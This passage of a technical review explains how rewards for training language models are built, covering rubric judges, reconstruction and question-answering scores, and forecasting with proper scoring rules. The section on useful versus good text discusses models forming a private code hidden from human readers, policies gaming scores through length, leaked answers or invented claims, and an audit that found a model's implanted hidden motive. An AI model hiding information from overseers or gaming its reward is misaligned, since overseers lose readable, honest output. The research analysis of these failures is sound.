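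A judge's accuracy on a fixed test is also a poor guide to its value in training, where the policy keeps writing new texts. The reward model that led a public leaderboard raised the mathematics average by less than a point. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained 32B judges on answers from other models, which made the judges more accurate on such answers but did not lead to better results for the policy. Liu and colleagues report that, after fine-tuning, judges that reasoned before grading matched a stronger model's grades about as well as judges that graded immediately, yet the policies trained on them turned out very differently.

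### From a single grade to a rubric

A judge asked only whether a plan is good has to decide what good means. A rubric settles part of that question in advance by listing criteria, usually for one prompt. In Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the judge marks each criterion as met ($c_j=1$) or not met ($c_j=0$), and the score is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

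Suppose a rubric for a chapter plan has three criteria. The plan should follow up the quarrel that ended the previous chapter (weight 3), give each main character a decision to make (weight 2) and fit into a single chapter (weight 1). If the judge finds that a plan meets the first and third, the score is

$$\frac{3\cdot1+2\cdot0+1\cdot1}{3+2+1}=\frac{4}{6}\approx0.67.$$

A plan that meets the second and third criteria also satisfies two of the three, but scores only 3/6. Dividing by the total weight keeps every score between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) uses the same average. It uses one trained model to write the rubric and another to mark each criterion and give a reason.

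Experts write the best-known rubrics, such as those physicians wrote for HealthBench, a test of 5,000 medical conversations. For training, Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics from reference answers, with about seven or eight criteria per question. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. The rubric gives weight 5 to using the formula, 5 to recommending about 150 and 4 to explaining why the first dose is only partial. A judge with this rubric can catch a plausible but dangerous answer of 780 without knowing the treatment guidelines.

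One study trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 HealthBench prompts with several kinds of score and tested it on 1,000 others. In the rubric runs shown here, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one grade from 1 to 10.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Single grade, no further information | 23.9% |
| Single grade, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
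| Rubric written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from reference answers | 35.9% |

Most of the gain over a plain grade came from using any rubric, even one written without a reference answer. Writing the rubrics with reference answers added about four points, and the model's rubrics did about as well as the physicians'. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which may favour policies trained on them. On a multiple-choice science test, which doesn't depend on rubrics, Gunjal and colleagues found a smaller advantage over training on a single grade, up to 7% in relative terms.

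The weights mattered less than one might expect from the formula. In a separate comparison, the result was 37.2% with labels marking criteria as essential or optional, and 38.8% without them. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. In the main experiments, letting the judge weigh the whole rubric also did better overall than adding up separate marks. Adding up marks makes it easier for a developer to see which criteria a text lost points on, but hand-picked weights may poorly reflect how much each criterion matters.

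A rubric written without reference answers has to come from the task alone. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) trains a small model to write such rubrics and gives the judge tools so it doesn't have to judge by reading alone. With 4-billion-parameter models, the method predicted preferences and trained policies better on average than 8-billion-parameter systems that compare responses in pairs. The advantage was clearest in instruction following.

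### Learning to plan research from published papers

Published papers can supply scoring criteria that the task alone doesn't. Goel and colleagues drew the machine learning portion of their training data from papers accepted at two large conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. For each paper, one language model proposed up to three research goals, each with 15 possible criteria and a reference solution summarised from the paper. A second language model cut the criteria to ten and kept the best goal. This gave 6,872 training goals, each from a different paper.

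One goal is to find an automatic way to improve the documentation that language models read before using software tools. Some of its criteria repeat requirements stated in the goal, such as working without human intervention. Others come only from the paper's solution, such as deciding when to stop revising by comparing successive versions of the documentation.

The policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, writes a plan from the goal alone. A frozen copy of the model grades the plan using the ten criteria, the reference solution and seven general guidelines. The guidelines cover, for example, whether the plan is specific, whether it overlooks a serious flaw and whether it takes more effort than necessary. The grader first lists the plan's weaknesses, because it was too lenient without this step. For each criterion, it then lists the guidelines that the relevant part of the plan violates, and the criterion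 counts as met only if the list is empty. The reward is the fraction of criteria met, minus a penalty if the plan exceeds 750 words. Without a limit, plans grew much longer, since a longer plan has more chances to meet a criterion. GRPO compares eight plans for each goal, with no KL penalty.

Goel and colleagues then asked 25 machine learning experts to compare plans from the trained model with plans from the original one. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 goals, at 45 minutes per comparison, for a total of 225 hours. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons and rated its plans 7.89 out of ten on average, against 7.31 for the original model's. All three experts preferred the trained model's plan on 31 goals and the original model's on 2. The experts also judged 84% of the criteria to be necessary for a good plan.

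| Question put to the experts | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which is more soundly designed? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with less needless complexity? | 36.4% |

The plans became more thorough but also more complicated. A list of requirements makes this likely, because adding a component can satisfy another criterion, while removing one rarely does. One guideline covered needless effort, but the grader applied it poorly. The plans became more efficient according to its scores but less efficient according to a stronger model's. The experts still preferred the trained model overall, so they valued the extra rigour more than they minded the complexity.

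Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, object that criteria that repeat the goal let a policy earn reward by paraphrasing it. They found that a reader could infer between 11.9% and 34.1% of the criteria in existing datasets from the question alone. *PaperGym* reduces this share to 3.7% by drawing its questions only from a paper's aims and background and basing its criteria on the paper's methods and experiments. The objection is weaker against Goel and colleagues' grader, which rejects vague claims to have met a requirement. Following stated constraints is also part of good planning, and models often fail at it. But criteria that repeat the goal add no information from the paper, and that information is the main reason for using papers.

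### Why an equally able grader can teach

A frozen copy of a model can improve the model it came from because the two do different tasks with different information, even though they start with the same abilities. In the documentation example, the policy has to produce a stopping rule without a hint. The grader is given the requirement that a good plan include one and only has to check whether this plan does.

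Suppose one of the policy's eight plans includes a stopping rule and the plans are otherwise equally good. That plan meets one more criterion than the others, so it scores 0.1 higher. Its advantage is then 2.65 and each of the others has −0.38, so the update makes a stopping rule more likely. The policy is never shown the criterion, but it receives information from the paper through the score. One such update teaches little that is useful elsewhere. Over thousands of goals, the habits that many rubrics reward, such as testing rival explanations, are reinforced most. Results across fields fit this account. A policy trained only on medical papers improved by 15% in relative terms on machine learning goals, as judged by three stronger models, and gains also appeared on preprints newer than the models.

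Goel and colleagues tested the idea more directly in a smaller experiment. They trained Qwen3-4B with a grader of the same size and had Claude Sonnet 4 count the criteria its plans met. Training raised the share of criteria met from 12.0% to 21.7%. The share still rose to 20.0% when the grader had no reference solution, so most of the gain did not depend on one. A 30-billion-parameter grader raised the share further, to 23.3%, and also removing the KL penalty raised it to 29.7%. Fine-tuning on the reference solutions lowered the share to 3.4%. The model picked up their style but began to miss requirements stated in the goal.

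Experiments that measured only grading also suggest that judges do better with information about the specific problem. *Graders should cheat* (2025) gave model judges solutions or guidelines for each problem. On Vibe-Eval, a benchmark with answers graded by five people, these judges matched the average human grade better than individual human graders did. In the mathematics experiments of Whitehouse and colleagues, giving the untrained 32B judge a reference answer raised its accuracy by 16 points.

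Extra information helps only if the grader can use it and the policy sometimes writes what the rubric rewards. Goel and colleagues found Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B too lenient as graders, so they used the 30B model as the grader when training them. Wang and colleagues had a 4B model grade a 1.7B policy because the smaller model could not grade reliably. If the rubric rewards a stopping rule but none of the eight plans contains one, that criterion adds zero to every score and has no effect. Goel and colleagues accordingly describe their training as drawing out planning abilities the model already has, and they leave teaching new ones to better learning methods.

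### What the judges cost, how noisy they are and what they can see

Human grading takes the most time. In the expert study, grading two plans took 45 minutes. At that pace, grading eight plans for each of the 6,872 training goals would take about 20,000 hours. A preference reward model needs human judgement mainly at the start. Once trained, it scores a text without generating any, so each further score takes little compute.

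A model judge that reasons uses more compute for each judgment. Liu and colleagues used four machines with eight graphics processors each to train the policy, and another four machines just to run the judge. Rubrics can increase the compute further if the judge checks each criterion in a separate call, but small runs are affordable. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a judging cost of about $12 for 50 training steps on some 320 prompts, with seven or eight criteria for each prompt. The $12 doesn't include the time experts had already spent choosing those criteria.

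All judges are noisy, including people. The researchers in the summarisation study agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons, and a reward model fitted to such choices can't be much more reliable than the choices themselves. Model judges can be very consistent. When Wang and colleagues had four models grade the same plans five times at the least random setting, the scores barely changed, though consistent scores can still be wrong.

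Agreement between different judges is more informative. Goel and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Three frontier models had a kappa between 0.37 and 0.42 when judging whether a plan met a criterion. They agreed more on whether the plan covered everything the criterion required (about 0.6) and less on whether it was well justified (below 0.35). Kappa was mostly below 0.30 for judgements of which of two plans was better overall, partly because the trained model often won, which leaves less room to agree beyond chance. Specific criteria seem to make judgements more reproducible, as long as they concern something a reader can find in the text.

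The models were much stricter than the human experts. When most experts considered a criterion met, individual models agreed only 22% to 49% of the time. The ranking of the plans matters more for training. GPT-5 agreed with the majority of experts on which plan was better 75% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4, which Goel and colleagues used to decide when to stop training, agreed 50% of the time.

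The judges also use different information. A preference reward model scores a text using only the prompt, the text and what it learned in training, so it can't be given a separate note that a particular patient should get 150 units and not 780. A model judge can follow new instructions and work through an argument. A rubric gives it facts about the particular prompt, but the judge may then overlook anything the rubric omits, such as whether a plan is worth the effort. All of these judges score a text only by reading it. Even the experts who expected better outcomes from the trained model's plans were predicting, since nobody carried out the research.

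## Scores from what another model can do with the text

A text can also earn its score by being useful to a second model, as a chapter plan is when it helps a frozen model predict the real next chapter. Whether anyone would call it a good plan doesn't matter. In general,

$$r(x,y)=T(x,y,m)-T(x,\varnothing,m),$$

where $T$ measures how well the second model does its task, $\varnothing$ stands for an attempt without the text, and $m$ is the material that decides the result, such as the real chapter or the answers to a set of questions. Some methods leave out the subtraction, which makes no difference within a group because the second term is the same for every text written for one prompt.

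The text can help only if it supplies something the second model lacks. In the novel experiment, neither model has the next chapter, so a plan helps by stating what the policy has inferred from the story so far. In the other experiments, the policy reads a long document or an activation that the second model doesn't have full access to, so the text has to contain the missing information.

### Predicting the real next chapter

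Gurung and Lapata's reward uses perplexity. For a chapter $m$ of $N$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(m\mid x)=\exp\Big(-\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(m_t\mid x,m_{<t})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely ones. Gurung and Lapata have the frozen model compute this from the story material $x$ alone and again with the plan $y$ added. The improvement is the percentage by which perplexity falls:

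$$I(x,y,m)=\left[1-\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(m\mid x,y)}{\mathrm{PPL}(m\mid x)}\right]\times100.$$

The perplexity without a plan doesn't depend on the policy, so it needs computing only once per chapter, before training begins. The improvement then becomes a reward in four steps:

$$R=\begin{cases}0 & I<0.05\\ 0.5 & 0.05\le I<1\\ 0.9 & 1\le I<2\\ 1 & I\ge 2\end{cases}$$

Suppose a plan lowers perplexity from 20.0 to 19.7. The improvement is $(1-19.7/20.0)\times100=1.5\%$, and the plan scores 0.9. A plan that lowered perplexity to 19.9 would score 0.5, and one that raised it to 20.1 would score 0. The 1.5% is an average over every token, so it compounds over the length of the text. It makes a chapter of 2,000 tokens more than ten trillion times as probable, since $(20/19.7)^{2000}\approx10^{13}$.

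Before training, the policy's plans made prediction worse by 0.06% on average. The low first threshold matters at this stage because large improvements are rare, and it gives half the maximum reward for almost any improvement. However, the steps give the same reward to a plan that improves prediction by 2% and one that improves it by 10%, so ties within a group are more likely.

The 1,004 training examples came from 22 of the 30 books, which left four for validation and four for testing. On science fiction, planning improved prediction on the test books by an average of 0.68% before training and 1.68% after. On historical fiction, it made prediction 0.33% worse before training and 0.60% better after.

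Because a better prediction may not make a better story, Gurung and Lapata also had readers who worked in creative writing compare chapters in pairs. The frozen model wrote these chapters at five points in each test book. Each comparison between two methods uses 20 pairs of chapters, with one judgement per pair. The percentages below are estimates from the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Quality | Trained plan preferred to no plan | Trained plan preferred to untrained plan |
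|---|---|---|
| Plot | 52.9% | 62.5% |
| Characters | 46.7% | 61.5% |
| Creativity | 81.2% | 70.6% |
| Development | 52.9% | 66.7% |
| Language | 80.0% | 58.8% |
| Overall | 76.5% | 64.7% |

The 64.7% result is the better test of the reward because both models in that comparison planned before writing, but it is weak evidence on its own. A coin tossed 20 times lands heads 13 or more times in about 13% of attempts, and 15 or more times, close to the 76.5% result, in only 2%. Trained plans had almost no advantage over no plan on plot. This is odd, since one would expect a plan to improve plot, but 20 judgements are too few to read much into one row.

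Length doesn't explain the preferences. Chapters averaged about 1,480 words with trained plans, 1,487 with no plan and 1,568 with untrained plans. When Gurung and Lapata repeated the experiment with a model of 3 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, the benefit was smaller, and readers preferred the untrained plans for creativity and language.

They also tested the reward's central assumption directly, by comparing the improvement in perplexity with readers' choices. The rank correlation was 0.33 over 60 comparisons, which is unlikely to be chance ($p=0.01$) but leaves most of the variation in readers' choices unexplained. One likely reason is that the score uses a single chapter as its target. A plan for a different and equally good chapter can make the real one harder to predict, and then it gets no reward. A plan can also help prediction by naming the right people and places, which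 may do little to improve the story. The real chapter was a good target, since readers in early trials almost always preferred it to a generated one.

### Rebuilding an activation from a description

When the text describes a network's activation, the second model's task is to recover a list of numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start both the policy and the reconstructor as copies of the network under study, which itself stays frozen. The policy receives an activation $h$ in the place where a token would normally go and writes a description $y$, from which the reconstructor $g_\psi$ estimates the activation. The loss is the squared distance between the activation and the estimate:

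$$\mathcal L(\theta,\psi)=\mathbb E_{h}\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h)}\big[\lVert h-g_\psi(y)\rVert^2\big]$$

Each training step updates both models on the same descriptions. The reconstructor learns by supervised regression to minimize the squared distance between its output and the original activation. The policy learns by reinforcement learning (GRPO, in the versions for open models), with the negative of that distance as its reward. Within a step, the policy's update treats the reconstructor as fixed.

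The supervised warm start is needed because a language model that has not been trained on activations in place of tokens writes nonsense about them. The researchers cut passages of text at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each passage up to the cut. They then trained the policy to write this summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to recover the activation from the summary. The summary describes the input text, not necessarily the information the network retained from it.

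To track progress, the researchers use the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal L}{\mathbb E_h\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

The denominator is the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar h$, whatever the description. If that error is 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the fraction is 0.70. Training on summaries typically brought the fraction to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The fraction grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further gain took much more training than the last.

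To check that the descriptions were improving, and not just the reconstructor, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions on facts that the activations should contain, such as user traits revealed in the conversation. Scores on five of these tests rose during training for three Claude models. Some gains were small, such as the rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test for Claude Opus 4.6.

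An intervention gives stronger evidence that the descriptions carry real content. Given a first line about a carrot that ends in "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentions a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit in this description to a mouse and the carrot to cheese. They used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into activations, then added the difference to the model's own activation. At a high enough strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

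The descriptions also helped with a task outside training. Anthropic had an AI agent investigate a model that researchers had given a hidden motive. The agent had no access to the data that had implanted the motive. It found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts when it could read the descriptions, and in less than 3% with other tools.

However, many details in the descriptions are false. One description of the carrot couplet quotes "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Another, for a passage about Korean historical records, names a chronicle that the passage never mentions. The error rate was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Anthropic therefore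 reads the descriptions for their themes and looks for independent confirmation before relying on them.

### Rebuilding the missing parts of a record

Reconstruction works for ordinary text as well. An AI agent on a long task builds up a record of its actions and their results, and rereading the whole record at each step takes a lot of computation. *SumOne* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model, with 2 billion parameters, to replace the older part of the record with a summary. The training data was about 5,000 records from web searches and programming tasks, with no reference summaries.

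The policy reads the older record and summarises it. A program then divides the same record into blocks of about 512 tokens and hides half of them. A frozen model with 9 billion parameters reads the summary and the visible blocks, and writes out what it thinks the hidden blocks contained. Finally, a model judge compares each rebuilt block with the original. Recall, $r_i$, is the share of the original content that the rebuilt block recovers, and precision, $p_i$, is the share of the rebuilt content that the original supports. With $\Omega$ as the set of hidden blocks, the score for a summary $y$ is

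$$R(y)=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i\in\Omega}(r_i+p_i)-\lambda\frac{|y|}{L_{\max}},$$

where $|y|$ is the summary's length, $L_{\max}$ is the longest length allowed and $\lambda$ sets the price of length. If two hidden blocks have recalls of 0.6 and 0.4 and precisions of 0.8 and 0.6, the first term is 1.2. If the summary also uses half its allowance and $\lambda=0.1$, the score is 1.15.

Hiding half the record worked better than hiding a quarter or three quarters. With a quarter hidden, the frozen model can infer much of the missing content from the visible blocks, so the score depends less on the summary. Zhang and colleagues suspect that hiding three quarters makes the task too hard and the score too noisy.

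They also directly compared training on this score with training on a judge's grade for the summary itself. Both runs used the same starting model, training data, number of steps and length penalty. The table gives the results on DeepSearchQA (web research), SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) and LongMemEval-S (questions about long conversations).

| What the agent or answering model reads | DeepSearchQA | SWE-bench Verified | LongMemEval-S |
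|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Summaries from the untrained 2B model | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Summaries trained on a judge's grade | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Summaries trained on reconstruction | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

Reconstruction was a better training signal than the judge's grade on all three tests. On the two agent tasks, it came within 0.04 of the full record at about a quarter of the cost or less. On LongMemEval-S, training on the judge's grade made the summaries worse than those from the untrained model, although it did best on questions about facts that had changed during the conversation (0.71, against 0.43 for reconstruction). The reconstruction score still needs a judge, but its task is narrower because it has the original block to compare with and doesn't have to decide what makes a summary good.

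The gap on LongMemEval-S, 0.47 against 0.77, is much wider than on the agent tasks. An agent that has lost a detail can often search for it again or reopen a file, but a model answering questions about a past conversation has only the summary.

### Answering questions from a summary alone

Reconstruction rewards a summary for keeping every part of a record. If the developers know what readers will want from a summary, they can reward that instead. Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, trained a model to read scientific papers in pieces of about 500 tokens. After each piece, the model rewrites a running summary of at most 500 tokens, and it can't reread earlier pieces. After the last piece, a frozen model answers five multiple-choice questions about the paper using only the summary.

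Each question has four possible answers and a fifth option, that the summary doesn't contain enough information. A correct answer earns 1, the fifth option earns 0 and a wrong answer costs 1/3. A blind guess among the four answers is then worth

$$\tfrac14\cdot1+\tfrac34\cdot\left(-\tfrac13\right)=0$$

on average, the same as declining to answer. If the answering model is right with probability $p$, the expected mark is $(4p-1)/3$, which is positive only when $p$ is above one quarter. A summary that rules out one wrong answer raises $p$ to one third and the expected mark to 1/9, so partial information still earns something. Without the penalty, a summary with no relevant information would score 25%.

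On 338 papers kept out of training, the average mark was 31.3% for a model given only instructions, 54.4% after reinforcement learning on the marks alone, and 66.4% with the full method. With the full method, the answering model declined 32.0% of the questions, which together with the average mark implies that it answered about 67% correctly and only about 1% wrongly. The training therefore mainly increased the number of questions that could be answered from the summaries.

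The full method adds two rewards after each piece of the paper, because a mark that arrives after 20 or more rewrites gives little indication of which rewrite lost a detail. One of them is close to Gurung and Lapata's reward. A separately trained model, the critic, estimates the probability of the target answers $m$ with the summary $y$ and without it:

$$r_{\text{pred}}=\frac{1}{|m|}\sum_i\big[\log q(m_i\mid m_{<i},y)-\log q(m_i\mid m_{<i},\varnothing)\big]$$

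When Jeong and colleagues compared summaries of different papers, the critic's raw log-probability had a correlation of only 0.05 with the mark a summary would earn, because it mostly reflected how hard a paper's questions were. The subtraction raised the correlation to 0.32. The other added reward favours summaries that follow from what the policy has just read. Both added rewards fade out partway through training. Keeping them to the end left the average mark at 57.1%, so they were more useful early in training than throughout it.

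The questions can also be about a person. In *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (Berthon and van der Schaar, 2025), a policy reads a student's answers to 50 arithmetic questions and describes what the student knows. A frozen model then uses only this description to predict whether the student will get each of 20 other questions right. If 17 of the 20 predictions are correct, the description scores 0.85.

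In this experiment, Berthon and van der Schaar simulated students with known skills and misconceptions so they could compare the descriptions with the truth. GPT-4o predicted 98% of the answers correctly when given a perfect description, so the hard part is writing the description. They trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 800 students, and its descriptions of 200 new students soon led to more accurate predictions than GPT-4o's descriptions did. According to a GPT-5 judge, the trained model's descriptions also became more specific and matched the students' true skills better.

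However, the descriptions didn't become significantly better at detecting misconceptions, and they invented about as many as before. The way the reward is calculated may explain this. Suppose a student can't subtract and also gets every multiplication by 9 wrong. Subtraction makes up about a quarter of the questions, so missing that weakness could make five of 20 predictions wrong. Multiplication by 9 might come up once, so missing it would lower the score by only 0.05. A teacher might value the second finding more because it identifies a specific error to correct, but the score weights each fact by how often it changes a prediction. Developers can add a term that rewards the policy for reporting misconceptions, and Berthon and van der Schaar show that this steers what the descriptions mention.

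### When useful text is not good text

All these methods assume that a text which helps the second model is also good by the standards people care about. This assumption can fail in several ways, and the experiments test some of them.

The two models could develop a private code, in which the text carries information that a human reader can't see, because the reconstruction loss doesn't require readable language. In early runs without the starting summaries, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sometimes got garbled text while the fraction of variance explained kept rising. The starting summaries, together with a KL penalty, kept the later descriptions readable. To look for subtler codes, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. These changes would break a code that depended on exact wording or order, but the reconstructor did only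 slightly worse, and the gap didn't widen as training went on. This is good evidence against a code in these runs, though the researchers think one would probably emerge under enough optimisation.

Freezing the second model reduces the danger, since it can't learn new meanings for words during training. But the policy can still find unusual strings that happen to score well. When Jeong and colleagues trained on their two added rewards without the question-based score, the summaries drifted towards terse fragments.

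The second model can also succeed without help from the text if the questions give away their answers. In the first version of the questions about scientific papers, a model with no summary picked the right answer 67.5% of the time. Jeong and colleagues rewrote the wrong answers to match the right one in length and shuffled the order, and the figure fell to 27.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Even then, a vague summary could reveal a paper's topic, and the answering model could use general knowledge to work out the answer. When that model had to choose one of the four answers, the summaries from every method scored between 87.7% and 94.0%. An untrained model's 100-token summaries seemed nearly as good as any under that rule, at 88.3%, but they scored only 7.0% when the answering model could decline to answer and lost marks for errors.

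Descriptions of activations sometimes also leak information by quoting the original passage word for word, which helps the reconstructor but doesn't help a reader understand the network. The limit of about 500 tokens prevents complete copying, because the training passages are longer. Berthon and van der Schaar avoid this by scoring predictions on new questions, where a description that only lists the student's old answers is of limited use.

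Longer text can carry more information, so scoring by usefulness tends to reward length. A fixed length limit is the cleanest way to control for this. Jeong and colleagues' trained summaries averaged 428 tokens and the untrained ones 469, so length can't explain the higher marks. With a limit of 100 tokens, their trained model scored 34.3%, slightly better than the untrained one with 500. A length penalty is harder to set. Zhang and colleagues found that $\lambda=0.1$ worked best. A weaker penalty let summaries grow without a matching benefit, and a stronger one made them drop useful facts. Even with this penalty, their trained summaries on software tasks were 31% of the original length, compared with 23% for the untrained model's, so some of the gain over the untrained model may come from the extra length.

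False statements can persist because they often don't lower the score. If 100 tokens of a 500-token text are enough to answer the questions, the policy can fill the rest with plausible inventions and get the same score. Jeong and colleagues make this argument formally and point out that it also applies to reconstruction, since adding an invented sentence to the true ones need not make the original harder to recover. The results for activation descriptions fit this account. Deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was noisy and didn't reduce the rate of false claims.

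The reward for claims that follow from the source is meant to close this gap, but its results are mixed. In a second task, where the policy keeps notes on a user during a conversation, adding this reward lowered the share of claims that contradicted the conversation from 6.5% to 4.3%. On scientific papers, where the policy invented little even without the reward, adding it raised the average mark from 51.5% to 66.4%, but the share of claims that the paper supported fell from 98.4% to 97.5%.

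Writing quality suffers if the second model can use badly written text. The prose in the activation descriptions got steadily worse during training, as one would expect when the reward doesn't depend on clear writing. This matters little for a chapter plan that only another model uses, as long as the chapter comes out well. But a report on a student's progress is for a teacher, so its prose needs a separate score.

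A text that is accurate and helpful for the scored task may do harm in a slightly different one. In the conversation task, the score measured how accurately the final notes described the user's goals and preferences. Two simpler methods, trained on this score without the added rewards, reached 8.8 and 9.0 out of ten, about the same as the full method's 9.0. Jeong and colleagues then gave the notes to an assistant that could otherwise see only the latest exchange, and had GPT-4.1 rate how satisfied the user would be. With notes from the two simpler methods, the assistant was rated about 0.3 points lower than with no notes, while the full method's notes made almost no difference (+0.05). The score had covered only the notes at the end of the conversation, but the assistant relied on the notes at every turn, and wrong guesses in earlier notes misled it.

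## Scores from events that happen after the text is written

If a later event determines the score $R(x,y,m)$, the material $m$ doesn't exist yet when the policy writes its text. When the text is a forecast, the evaluator only has to compare it with what happened, not judge whether the argument is convincing. But the score arrives late, and it depends partly on luck, since a sound forecast can turn out wrong.

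Developers can avoid the wait by using events whose outcomes are already known and showing the policy only what people knew beforehand. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the outcome may still leak in through search results or the model's training data. Developers can also train a reward model on past events, such as which advertisements people clicked on, and use its predictions as the score.

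### Why an honest probability earns the most

In a typical forecasting task, the policy reads a yes-or-no question, reasons about it in text and states a probability $p$ that the event will happen. The outcome $z$ is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the negative squared error:

$$R=-(p-z)^2$$

The squared error itself is called the Brier score, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.5 always has a Brier score of 0.25. If the true chance of the event is $q$, the average reward is

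$$\mathbb E[R]=-q(1-p)^2-(1-q)p^2=-q(1-q)-(p-q)^2.$$

The first term depends only on how uncertain the event is. The second is zero when $p=q$ and negative otherwise, so the policy gets the highest average reward by stating the true chance, $q$. If $q$ is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 averages −0.21, 0.5 averages −0.25 and 1.0 averages −0.30. The plain distance $-|p-z|$ would instead favor exaggeration, because a forecast of 0.7 would average −0.42 and 1.0 would average −0.30. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if the true probability always gets the highest average score.

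An individual score can favour a worse forecast by luck. An event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten, and then the honest forecast of 0.7 earns −0.49 while a poor forecast of 0.2 earns −0.04. Comparing forecasts within a group doesn't remove this luck, because every forecast in the group is scored against the same outcome. The update favours the forecasts closest to that outcome, along with the reasoning that led to them, and this luck averages out only over many questions. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of American presidential elections, which are hard to predict and happen only once every four years. There are too few of them for good and bad luck to cancel, unless the policy can also learn from other kinds of elections.

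### Training on settled questions

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, took 10,000 settled questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date when betting was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model was a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, already trained to reason in text. In a second set of runs, they added 100,000 automatically generated questions. They tested the models on 1,265 Polymarket questions, all with forecast dates after the last training question was settled.

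In training, Turtel and colleagues gave answers with no readable probability a reward of −1, the worst possible, so the policy could never gain by failing to answer. In testing, they gave such answers a Brier score of 0.25, the same as a forecast of 0.5. If the equivalent reward of −0.25 had been used in training, the policy could have done better by writing something unreadable on any question where its forecasts averaged a lower reward.

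The table gives results for the larger training set. Calibration error measures how far stated probabilities are from actual frequencies, so a well-calibrated forecaster's 70% forecasts come true about 70% of the time. ReMax is a training algorithm that subtracts a learned baseline from each score and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
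| The 14B model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained with GRPO, without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The small model scored better than o1, a leading reasoning model of the time, but much worse than the market. Training with ReMax on only the 10,000 real questions had produced a score of 0.199. Turtel and colleagues then made two changes at once, adding the generated questions and combining seven forecasts, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the further gain.

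A forecaster that is less accurate than the market overall can still have information that market prices don't reflect. To test this, the researchers simulated a one-share bet on every test question, adding a cent to each price for costs. The ReMax model made a $52 profit on $433 of bets. Almost all the profit came from questions on which the market price was between 40% and 60%. When the market was confident, the model did no better than chance at betting against it. Real bets might also have moved the prices.

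### Waiting for the answer

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to forecast events that had not yet happened. Their system collects questions from 72 websites and keeps 500 a day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. At eight in the evening, the policy searches the web and makes four forecasts for each question. The system stores everything the policy wrote, looks up the outcomes the next evening, assigns the rewards and updates the weights with GRPO.

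Han and colleagues trained three small open models, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, for eight days and tested the saved versions from every day on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved over the eight days, though the researchers show these gains in charts without stating their size. The trained models also did better on a benchmark of multiple-choice and numerical questions that they hadn't trained on.

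Even with a one-day delay, the system discarded an average of 35.65% of the questions over five days because it could not find their answers at the scheduled time. Some events had been postponed or cancelled, and some websites were slow to publish. The policy therefore learned mostly from events with prompt, clear results, which may not be typical. With longer delays, the policy might also learn from texts it would no longer write, which is the problem DPO has with old pairs. Han and colleagues let the policy find betting odds through its searches. A policy that learned to look up the odds and repeat them would score well but learn little about forecasting events that nobody bets on.

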